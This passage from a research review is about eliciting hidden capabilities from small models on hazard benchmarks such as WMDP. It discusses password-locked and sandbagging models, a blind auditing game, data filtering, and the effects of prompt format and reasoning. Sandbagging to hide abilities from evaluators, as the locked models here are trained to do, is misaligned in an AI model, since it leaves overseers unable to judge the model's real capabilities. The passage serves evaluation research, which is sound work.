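Prompting beat fine-tuning on both password-locked models, which is surprising given how well fine-tuning worked for Le and colleagues. The most likely reason is the amount and kind of training data. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU and used only four in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred on multiple-choice questions. With so little data, results also vary widely by chance. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of the password-locked base model, the standard deviation across the five runs was 17 points. A single poor fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent.

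The effect of prompting also varied widely when Niyigaba and colleagues instructed larger models to answer badly. Five worked examples raised the WMDP score of Qwen3 32B from 30% to 64% but lowered that of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model from 25% to 20%. Success on a password-locked model is also weak evidence about how well prompting works in general. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locked models are a poor test of prompting because the team made no special effort to make the locks resist it.

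### An audit by people who did not know the answer

In most of these experiments, the people testing the elicitation methods knew which models were hiding some of their ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld that information from the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.) The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and the other had to work out which two. Both sandbagging models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to imitate Llama 3.1 8B.

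The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal states. They classified one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled them because one of the hiding models gained less from the prompts than some honest models, and honest models sometimes improved after prompts that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. The auditors then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

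Training was much better at restoring ability than at identifying which models had hidden it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration from the same test restored both hiding models to full performance or beyond, although the researchers trained one of them only after the game had ended. They also picked the stage of training with the highest test score, which will have inflated the results somewhat. Training on refused requests, to make the models more compliant, recovered none of the hidden ability. Training on a different test exposed the model that underperformed broadly but would have missed the one that hid only its hacking skills. Greenblatt and colleagues had found a similar result with subjects that they had not locked.

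The auditors also made the opposite mistake with one of the honest models, which was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that only made it look bigger. They put the probability that it was hiding something at 95%, partly because they expected a model of that apparent size to do better. Strong expectations based on size can lead an evaluator to suspect a hidden capability that doesn't exist or to overlook a real one in a small model.

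### Models that never saw the subject

In a separate line of work, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. The group, led by the research organisation EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, had a budget of $476,000 for the training runs, so most evaluators cannot afford this kind of control.

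The researchers compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed all flagged documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a second program checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. A comparison model was trained on the unfiltered data. All the models had the same design, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

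The filters probably removed nearly all the relevant material. In a check on documents labelled by experts or another model, the list of terms caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, along with many harmless ones. The filtered models kept most of their general ability. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered model 44.8% and the strongly filtered model 43.2%.

On the biology part of WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 52.8%, the strongly filtered one 39.9% and the weakly filtered one 41.2%. O'Brien and colleagues then dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, without the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones 34.7% and 33.9%. Under cloze scoring, the filtered models fell to about the guessing rate.

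These figures give a better baseline for the test than the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model trained on almost none of the specialist literature can still get about 40% of WMDP's biology questions right by using general biology and clues in the options. With a 40% baseline, the 55% score that Dombrowski and colleagues measured for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model corresponds to knowledge of only 25% of the answers, rather than the 40% estimated from blind guessing. The baseline will differ between models, so the new estimate is as rough as the old one.

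### Trying to raise the filtered models' scores

O'Brien and colleagues first put 16 solved questions in the prompt, none of them from the test, and repeated this three times. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. They also tested models that had been trained on all the data and had then undergone circuit breaking to suppress the knowledge. With the 16 examples, these suppressed models scored even lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, although they had learned the material and the filtered models had not. An evaluator therefore could not tell from a low score after careful prompting which kind of model had produced it.

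Fine-tuning distinguished the suppressed models from the filtered ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained both kinds on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. The suppressed models quickly regained their biology scores, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The articles had little to do with biology, so they could hardly have taught the suppressed models the answers, and the knowledge must already have been in those models.

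In a much heavier test, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on 24,453 scientific papers about the subject that the filters had removed. Each run went through the papers twice, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and took roughly 17 hours on two high-end data-centre chips. They did four runs per model. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, for more than ten times as long as models protected only by safeguards added after training. They caution that someone else might find a more effective way to train the models.

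The filtered models might have scored lower simply because they had less practice at answering exam questions, which the filter removed along with the biology texts that contained them. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one extra training on 98,764 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, after removing any that contained the flagged terms.

| Model | Before extra practice | After extra practice | Change |
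|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.55% | 45.62% | +2.07 |
| Weakly filtered | 33.87% | 35.83% | +1.96 |

The gap between the models stayed at just under 10 points, so lack of practice does not explain it. On 868 questions, the margin of error for a single score is about 3 points, so the 2-point gains could be partly chance, but the gap is far too large for that. The models had already trained on more than 8 billion tokens of instructions and exercises, many of them multiple-choice, and had little left to learn about the format. A model without that experience might gain much more from practice.

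### Revealing and teaching

The Wikipedia experiment is an unusually clear case of fine-tuning that revealed knowledge without teaching any. Training on papers about the subject is much harder to interpret, because the collection that O'Brien and colleagues used included some of the papers WMDP's questions came from. If a model whose prior knowledge was unknown improved after training on them, an evaluator couldn't tell whether it already had the answers or learned them from the papers.

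Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single demonstration can teach a model something new. In tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way, most models trained on one successful game could repeat its moves and score close to 100%. In the model that hid its hacking skills, the password raised the score on hacking exercises by 13 points, but training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The password's 13-point gain measures how much the model had been hiding, so most of the larger gain had another source. Taylor and colleagues warn that the larger gain could have misled an auditor about how much the model was holding back.

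Training can also improve a model's guessing without teaching it any correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues added biology documents full of deliberate errors to the training data to try to confuse the filtered models, but the models' scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

An ignorant model can help to separate these effects. An evaluator could give it the same training as the model under test and compare the gains:

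revealed knowledge ≈ gain of the tested model − gain of the ignorant model.

In the multiple-choice practice experiment, this comes to 2.07 − 1.96, or about 0.1 points, so the practice revealed almost no biology knowledge that the unfiltered model had failed to show before. The subtraction assumes that both models learn equally fast from the same material. That is doubtful when the material covers the subject being tested, because a model that already knows some of the subject probably learns more from each new text.

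A user who fine-tunes an open-weight model ends up with the capability whether the training reveals it or teaches it, but teaching it takes far more work. If one demonstration is enough, practically anyone who downloads the model has the capability, whereas if it takes hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text, the user has to find and prepare that text first. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and cite the cost of producing WMDP, although they concede that nobody knows how much data of what quality an attacker would need. The amount of training that preceded a rise in the score is therefore worth reporting along with the rise.

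### From hidden to merely unshown capabilities

Most small models that score low on a hazard test have not learned to hide anything, so it is uncertain how far results from locked models apply to them. Their low scores may instead come from misreading the instructions or from having to answer without working through the problem first.

A password-locked model has practised the good behaviour and can still produce it, so a little fine-tuning may be enough to bring it back. Greenblatt and colleagues think this could make fine-tuning look more effective than it would be on capabilities hidden for other reasons. They partly tested this concern on toy models with 18 million parameters. Models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that learned to hide it later, but the number was still small. Taylor and colleagues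 likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

There is also reason to expect ordinary under-elicitation to be the easier problem, since an ordinary model has not been trained to perform badly. Taylor and colleagues found a small example of under-elicitation in Llama 3.1 8B, which they used as an honest reference model. Training it on one demonstration raised its score on part of a general reasoning test by 10 points. A demonstration from a coding test gave the same gain, so the model probably already had the ability and was not learning the answers to the reasoning questions.

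Experiments on locked models test whether a method can reach a capability that some prompt would also have reached. As Greenblatt and colleagues point out, they were not meant to measure what the same model could do if a user gave it a search engine or other tools.

Even for locked models, a good record gives only a loose upper bound on the miss rate. Fine-tuning recovered at least 90% of the hidden performance on average in each of the eleven models that Le and colleagues locked with passwords. If those were eleven independent trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 1 − 0.05^(1/11), or about 24%. In the earlier invented example, a low score on a test with that miss rate would lower the probability that the model is capable from 20% to about 6%.

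The true uncertainty is larger because the eleven models were not independent, as the same researchers locked them all in much the same way. When the researchers added circuit breaking, fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth of what the model could do.

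## Question format, prompt wording and few-shot examples

An ordinary small model may score low because an awkward question layout keeps it from giving answers it could otherwise produce. A list of options can also inflate its score by letting it pick correct answers it couldn't produce unaided.

### With and without the answer options

WMDP normally shows the model four options and has it choose a letter, while cloze scoring withholds the list. O'Brien and colleagues gave each possible answer a cloze score based on its probability:

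score(*a*) = (1/*L*) Σᵢ log P(*a*ᵢ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ᵢ₋₁)

Here the *a*ᵢ are the tokens of answer *a*, and *L* is the answer's length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without dividing by length, long answers would nearly always score lower than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below 1.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their own unfiltered model and six open-weight models in both formats. They also separated the shortcut questions, whose answers a model can guess from the options alone. The table gives the percentage of WMDP's biology questions that each model answered correctly.

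| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Remaining 868 questions | Cloze scoring, 1,076 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.0 | 79.5 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | 63.9 | 85.7 | 53.7 | 38.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.3 | 86.7 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, chat | 66.4 | 87.7 | 56.5 | 45.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, chat | 69.6 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
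| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 72.4 | 89.1 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

O'Brien and colleagues used three larger models to find the shortcut questions. Given only the answer options, the models got 55%, 51% and 50% of the test right, about twice the rate expected from guessing, and all three were right on the same 405 questions. If their correct answers had been independent, all three would have been right on only about 180 questions, so the models were probably responding to much the same clues. For cloze scoring, the researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense without the list of options, such as those that include "All of the above".

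The columns therefore cover different sets of questions. Llama's fall from 72.4% to 64.6% comes entirely from leaving out the shortcut questions, because the format stayed the same. Its fall from 72.4% to 46.3% under cloze scoring reflects both a new format and a partly different set of questions, but most of it comes from the format. With the options in view, Llama answered about 922 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Even if it got all 197 of the dropped questions right, it still answered about 725 of the other 1,076 correctly, or 67%. Hiding the options therefore lowered its score by at least 21 points on the same questions. The same calculation gives a drop of at least 18 points for the base version of Gemma 3 4B.

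The earlier formula for blind guessing converts these scores into rough estimates of knowledge. Gemma's 61.0% corresponds to knowing 48% of the answers, its 52.4% to 37%, and its 36.2% to 15%. An evaluator could therefore report that the same model knows about half or about a seventh of the tested material, depending on which score they used.

The accurate score is probably somewhere between the multiple-choice and cloze scores. Options help a model that doesn't know the answer, so the multiple-choice score is likely to be too high. The cloze score is likely to be too low, because a model that knows the fact but would word it differently may give the reference answer a low probability and be marked wrong. The format can also change which model looks more knowledgeable. Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B started from the same base model, and Llama scores 3 points higher than Tülu with options but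 3.5 points lower without them.

Someone who wants to misuse a model has no answer options to show it, so they need the model to recall the answer, not just recognise it. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) found that one of their training methods strongly reduced a model's tendency to produce hazardous answers, but the model could still pick them out in multiple-choice questions. They consider recognition alone much less harmful.

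A low multiple-choice score is better evidence that a capability is absent than a low cloze score, because the model failed even with the options to help it. A model with a low cloze score might still have given the right answer in its own words. Free-text questions would settle that, but they bring back the problem of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested models on WMDP questions with and without options and, as its title indicates, links the letter-only format to less refusal.

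### Shortcut questions

The simplest clue to the right answer is length. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports 42%, perhaps because it measures length or handles ties differently. Both figures are far above the 25% expected from random guessing, and the rule requires no knowledge of biology. "All of the above" and "Both A and B" are also usually correct when they appear.

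The same work tested a chat version of Gemma with 2 billion parameters on all 24 orderings of the four options. The model was right in every ordering on only 172 questions, fewer than 15% of the test. Such consistent answers do not necessarily show knowledge, though random guessing would almost never produce them. On 39 of the 172 questions, the model also chose correctly in all 24 orderings when the question itself was missing. With a looser standard of 20 correct orderings out of 24, the number rises to 72. Shuffling the options exposes a preference for a particular letter but not for the longest option, because it does not change the options' lengths.

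The evidence on the cybersecurity questions is thinner. Sondej and Yang suppressed hazardous facts in Llama 3.1 8B, then retrained it on other facts from the same field to see whether the suppressed ones would return. The longest option was correct on 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions where retraining raised accuracy, and on one of the other seven (14%). With so few questions, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Wording also gives away some answers. One question asks what the max_len setting does in a software-testing program, and only the correct option mentions a maximum length.

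A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may be using relevant knowledge rather than a shortcut. Suppose the options are Mercury, Venus, Earth and Pluto. A model might infer that the question asks which one is not a planet, which requires some knowledge of astronomy. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, tried to separate such cases from real shortcuts. They had three leading models answer from the options alone and also guess the question. If the guess matched the real question, they did not count the success as a shortcut. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this reduced the share of questions flagged for shortcuts from 83% to 6%. They did not examine WMDP. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise concludes that success without the question does not by itself prove that a test is flawed.

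O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which had seen almost no specialist text on the subject, scored 49% and 57% on WMDP's 405 shortcut questions, so a model can answer many of them from general knowledge and clues. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the same questions, a lead of 17 to 24 points, but led by only about 9 points on the remaining 868. Specialist knowledge therefore made a bigger difference on the questions that looked guessable. Dropping them removes some correct answers that didn't require specialist knowledge, but it also removes questions that distinguish a knowledgeable model from an ignorant one. It is better to report scores with and without these questions than to replace the full score.

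Scores can also be affected by test questions being available online or badly written. When Balepur and colleagues checked MMLU, ten commercial models averaged 85% on questions that appear word for word online and 75% on the rest, possibly because the models had memorised some of them. WMDP has been public since March 2024, so newer small models may have seen its questions in training. Bad writing seems to lower scores. Across the 12 tests that Balepur and colleagues examined, the same models averaged 75% on questions with two or more writing faults and 83% on the rest. The questions may also have differed in difficulty, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the fault.

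### Order, layout and answer extraction

Models can change their answers to a multiple-choice question when its options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, took 1,140 MMLU questions and rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer at least once on 54.7% of the questions, and Qwen2.5 7B on 31.2%. Two commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so on 20% to 23%. On an easier set of school science questions, the figure fell to 30% for Llama and 14% for Qwen.

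Sometimes a model's bias toward one answer letter affects its score. In *Reasoning Beyond Bias*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 3.1 8B, for each option in turn, whether it believed that option was the most correct, and compared the probabilities of "Yes". On MMLU, the model chose C far too often and D far too rarely, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters.

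Such a preference doesn't always lower the score. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and chooses C whenever it doesn't know. If C is correct on a quarter of the questions, the model scores 55% on average, the same as if it guessed at random. If C is correct on 40% of them, it scores 64%. The preference lowers the score when it overrides partial knowledge, for example when the model's partial knowledge favours B, the correct answer, but it answers C.

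Instability and letter preference are separate problems. When Hanna and Feng told Llama to reason before answering, its accuracy became much more even across the four positions, but it still changed its answer on 53% of the questions. An evaluator who only checks that the model uses all four letters about equally would miss this instability.

Punctuation can matter too. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares five templates that differ only in capital letters, colons and brackets. On average, behaviour differed most between a plain template with headings such as "Answer:" and one that used "ANSWER::" instead.

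Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers, arranged in a chat template, show where each turn begins and ends. An evaluator can apply this template or leave it out, and the choice can affect scores. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) attempted to reproduce earlier results on mathematics problems with three Qwen models. With the chat template, all three scored below the published results at every level of difficulty. Without it, two of the three matched the published scores at some levels. Both this study and the original allowed only 50 tokens per answer, so these results may not hold for a test that lets the model write at length.

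Finally, the score depends on how the evaluator turns the model's output into an answer. Hanna and Feng let Qwen2.5 7B see the options and reply in its own words, then used two methods to match each reply to an option. When another language model did the matching, Qwen scored 1 point lower than when it chose a letter directly. When a program looked for matching text and similar meaning, Qwen scored 15 points lower than when it chose a letter, partly because the program could not match many replies to any option. Both methods scored the same replies, so the 14-point difference between them comes from the matching and not from what Qwen knows.

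### How far wording moves the score

According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small formatting changes could move LLaMA 2 13B's score by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the best and worst formats differed by as much as 56 points on one task, but the median gap over 53 tasks was 6.4 points. The 76-point figure is therefore an extreme case, and comes from a model slightly above the 10-billion-parameter cutoff. In a large 2024 study, Mizrahi and colleagues found significant differences in scores between paraphrased prompts.

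Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from the scoring method. They wrote 12 prompt templates that differed in how they worded the instructions, whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and how they asked for the answer. They tested seven models, four of them open-weight with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For multiple-choice tests, they compared two scoring methods. The first takes the option the model gives the highest probability. In the second, the model writes a reply and another language model judges whether it matches the correct answer.

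On ARC-Challenge, the school science test that Hanna and Feng also used, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% under probability scoring, depending on the template. Blind guessing gives about 25% on this test, so with the worst template the method detected almost none of the model's knowledge. With a judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. For the other three small models, the standard deviation with a judge was between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

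The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the scoring rule, because the models scored by a language model could write a full reply and the others could not. But Hua and colleagues found similarly little variation on a mathematics test where a well-designed program checked the answers, so scoring does not need a language model to keep variation low, as long as it accepts correct answers in different forms.

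A model's average score can stay steady across prompt templates even when its results on individual questions change. Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each of the three multiple-choice tests under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on 86% of the questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. On the other 48%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, but these changes largely cancelled out in the average.

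This matters for misuse because a person who needs one particular answer can keep rephrasing the question, and may get more from the model than its average score suggests if they can recognise a correct answer. Rankings were also less reliable on GPQA Diamond than on ARC-Challenge. With a judge, the correlation between the rankings of the four small models under different templates was 0.50 on GPQA Diamond and 0.92 on ARC-Challenge.

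Hanna and Feng, and Hua and colleagues, used general tests, so their results are only indirect evidence about WMDP or VCT. They suggest that wording moves a small model's average by a point or two if the scoring is sound, and by tens of points if it isn't. Unsound scoring is a risk on WMDP because evaluators often score it by letter probabilities, as Dombrowski and colleagues did. An evaluator of an open-weight model can check for this by adding up the probabilities of the four answer letters. If they total only a few per cent, the model was about to write something else, and the letter with the highest probability may be a poor indicator of what it knows.

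No single template seems to suit every model. Hua and colleagues cite an earlier study in which no format was consistently best, and report that changing the answer labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found that the best training template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets. An evaluator therefore has to try several prompts on each new model, which creates a statistical problem.

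### Reporting the best of several prompts

If an evaluator tries 16 prompts and reports the highest score, part of that score is luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Even if all 16 prompts were equally good, some would score higher than others by chance on a limited set of questions, and the evaluator would report the highest of those scores.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a model of the effect. For prompts with the same true accuracy, it implies that the best score exceeds the true accuracy on average by about

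κ × √(*d*/2*n*),

where *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the share of questions that one prompt gets right and another gets wrong. The factor κ depends on the number of prompts and is about 1.03 for 4 prompts and 1.77 for 16. Only disagreements between prompts matter, because a set of easy questions helps all of the prompts equally and gives none of them an advantage.

The table applies the formula to the hazard tests, assuming any two prompts disagree on 20% of the questions. The results are in percentage points.

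| Test | Questions | Best of 4 prompts | Best of 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, text only | 101 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

If an evaluator tried 16 prompts and the highest-scoring one raised a VCT score by 5 points, the evaluator would have no reason to think that prompt was better than the others. On WMDP's biology questions, the same rise would be hard to explain by luck alone.

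Hu and Tang measured how much choosing prompts by their scores on a small set of questions inflates those scores, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for general tasks, such as sorting questions by type and solving school mathematics problems, and kept a new version if it scored better. When versions were compared on 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. These gaps are larger than a single choice would produce, because the models reused the same questions for many rounds.

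Some of the improvement from rewriting prompts was real. On one task, at least 75% of first attempts to improve a one-sentence instruction succeeded. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites helped, depending on the model and task, and using a stronger model to write them changed little. This suggests that an evaluator should replace a careless prompt with a careful one, but may gain little from refining it further.

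The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model's parameters never change. The bias comes from the evaluator's choice of prompt, not from the model memorising the questions.

Held-out questions remove the bias but not the random error. Hu and Tang found that 64 held-out questions were enough to make the reported gains right on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. On VCT, using half of the 101 questions to choose the prompt would leave about 50 for the final score. At an accuracy near 24%, the margin of error would be plus or minus 12 points. The evaluator could instead choose the prompt on a harmless test in the same format and use all of VCT for the final score,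 but the best prompt for one test may not be the best for the other.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to use the questions more efficiently. The evaluator first fixes a shortlist of prompts, then randomly splits a fresh pool of questions in two many times. In each split, the evaluator uses one part to set the weight of each prompt and the other to compute the scores, then averages the results over all the splits. In their experiments with eleven open-weight models, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

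The method needs adjusting for capability tests, however. Zhang and colleagues weight each prompt in proportion to e^(score/τ), with τ = 1 in their main experiments. Prompts that score 50% and 60% then get weights of 0.475 and 0.525, so the result is close to a plain average of the two scores. An evaluator who wants to know how well the model does with its best prompt would need a much smaller τ. At τ = 0.01, nearly all the weight goes to the better prompt.

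The winner's curse makes a model look more capable than it is, so the error is on the safe side when an evaluator claims that the model is below a danger threshold. It does more harm when the evaluator wants to know how much elicitation helped, because a lucky prompt makes the elicitation gap look larger than it is. Anyone who uses that gap to set a safety margin for other models will carry the error over.

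### Few-shot examples

Solved examples can show the model that the answer is a single letter, that it should give a number without an explanation, or that several statements may be correct, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned unless one of them contains it. Even with 16 examples in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues' data-filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one.

One solved example in a prompt can fix the format of a model's answers. An earlier paper had reported that models solved more mathematics problems if a small added program chose which of their layers to skip or repeat. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* tested this on the original problems with the original prompt and found the gain only for Qwen3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, whose output the prompt had disrupted. The gain disappeared with a prompt that contained one solved example,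 which led the paper to conclude that the method had mainly been repairing badly formatted answers. An evaluator who compares an elaborate elicitation method with a faulty default prompt can likewise mistake a formatting fix for a gain in capability.

Few-shot examples should matter most for base models, which are trained only to continue text. Given a bare exam question, a base model may continue with a second question or a forum discussion of the first, whereas a chat model has learned to answer. Letter-probability scoring removes most of this difference because the model doesn't have to generate any text. In O'Brien and colleagues' table, the base and chat versions of OLMo 2 7B score within a point of each other on the full biology test, with the chat version lower, and those of Gemma 3 4B score within 3 points of each other.

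The Gemma result also shows that a gain from better test-taking can look like a gain in knowledge. The chat version answered about 36 more questions correctly than the base version, and 25 of those were among the 405 shortcut questions. On the other 868 questions, the gain was 11, or 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Training the model to follow instructions seems to have made it better at using clues in the options but barely changed how much biology it could show. Examples in the prompt might have a similar effect, so evaluators could check whether any gain from them also appears on questions that are hard to guess.

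O'Brien and colleagues report no few-shot scores in their comparison of ordinary open models, and few studies directly measure how much few-shot examples raise such models' WMDP scores. The nearest evidence is their experiment with multiple-choice practice, which raised scores by only about 2 points, so a handful of examples probably adds little for a model that already knows the format. Models less familiar with the format could gain more, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in 2024 that familiarity with the test format explained much of the difference in scores between models.

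VCT scores may have more room to improve with better prompting. The test gives no partial credit, so a model used to single-answer exams may fail every question that has two or three correct statements by picking only one, even if that one is right. One solved example with several correct statements could fix this, so a low VCT score from a prompt without examples is weak evidence of low capability until the evaluator has checked how many statements the model usually selects.

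*EvalSafetyGap* reports that the sensitivity to formatting that Sclar and colleagues measured persisted when they added more examples, used larger models or tested models trained to follow instructions. Each set of examples is also another prompt to try, so an evaluator who tests ten sets and keeps the best needs held-out questions just as much as one who tests ten wordings.

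## Chain-of-thought and repeated sampling

Besides improving the prompt with clearer wording and solved examples, an evaluator can give the model more computation per question by letting it write out its reasoning or by sampling many answers. Both methods still require little compute with a small model, so anyone who downloads the weights can use them too.

### Reasoning on multi-step questions

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer a multiple-choice question immediately with a letter, it must do all its work before writing that letter. If it reasons in writing first, it can use the intermediate results it has written in later steps.

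If written reasoning helps by letting a model record intermediate results, it should help much more with calculation than with recall. To work out how much salt is in 5 millilitres of a solution that started at 20 grams per litre and went through three tenfold dilutions, a model can write down the concentration after each dilution, so it only has to divide by ten each time. A question about which organelle makes most of a cell's ATP has no intermediate result to write down.

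The evidence up to 2024 largely fitted this account. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic puzzles. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with chain-of-thought and 56.1% without it.

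They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for five small models. The "soft reasoning" column covers problems in everyday language, such as murder mysteries and law-school admission questions.

| Model | Knowledge: direct / reasoning | Mathematics: direct / reasoning | Soft reasoning: direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.1 / 46.6 | 9.3 / 17.2 | 37.2 / 37.6 |
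| Mistral 7B | 62.0 / 64.5 | 10.9 / 28.9 | 48.6 / 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 65.2 / 71.3 | 15.9 / 53.5 | 54.4 / 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 74.1 | 16.0 / 47.8 | 55.0 / 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9 / 76.9 | 18.5 / 50.5 | 58.2 / 60.5 |

The gains of 2 to 6 points on knowledge tests probably overstate the effect on recall, because those tests include calculation. On MMLU, the small models in the table gained between 2.4 and 5.1 points. Sprague and colleagues split the MMLU questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Questions with one accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain. If prompting these models to reason affects WMDP's biology questions as it does MMLU questions without an equals sign, it would barely change their scores.

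Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of a calculation benefits from chain-of-thought. They had models write a plan for solving a problem as a short program, then compared ways of carrying it out. On many datasets, models that answered immediately after planning got only a small part of the benefit. Most of it came from writing out the steps, and running the program on a computer usually did better still. Chain-of-thought is therefore likely to help more on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, many of which involve reading code, than on its biology questions.

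The results on the science test GPQA are probably unusable. All 14 models scored between 18% and 28%, with or without reasoning, on a four-option test where guessing would score about 25%. Even GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored only 24% with reasoning and 26% without, which suggests a fault in the prompt, the answer key or the program that extracted the answers.

### Reasoning and recall

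The models in that study reasoned because they were prompted to. Many newer small models are trained to reason at length, and some have a switch that turns this reasoning on or off, which allows a cleaner comparison. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, used the switch on Qwen3 8B. They ran two general tests in which the model had no access to documents or search.

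SimpleQA asks for single obscure facts, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Qwen3 8B scored 3.8% without reasoning and 3.3% with it, a drop of about four questions in a sample of 800, which could easily be chance. FRAMES asks questions that combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Qwen3 8B's score on FRAMES roughly doubled with reasoning, from 8.3% to 17.0%. Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern.

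The SimpleQA prompt included an instruction to answer only when sure, which complicates the result. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B attempted 81% of the questions and got about 5% of those right. With reasoning, it attempted only 33% and got about 10% of those right. The overall score therefore combines the drop in attempts with any change in recall. To measure what a model can do, an evaluator should ask for its best guess on every question.

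Zhao and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a result from information theory. Let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model and *R* its final response. Then

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*),

where I(*A*; *R*) is the mutual information between *A* and *R*, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. However long the model reasons, and however many answers it gives, its response can't contain more information about the correct answer than its parameters do. The argument assumes facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday. It also sets only a ceiling. A model that answers at once may fall well short of what its parameters contain, and reasoning could then close part of the gap.

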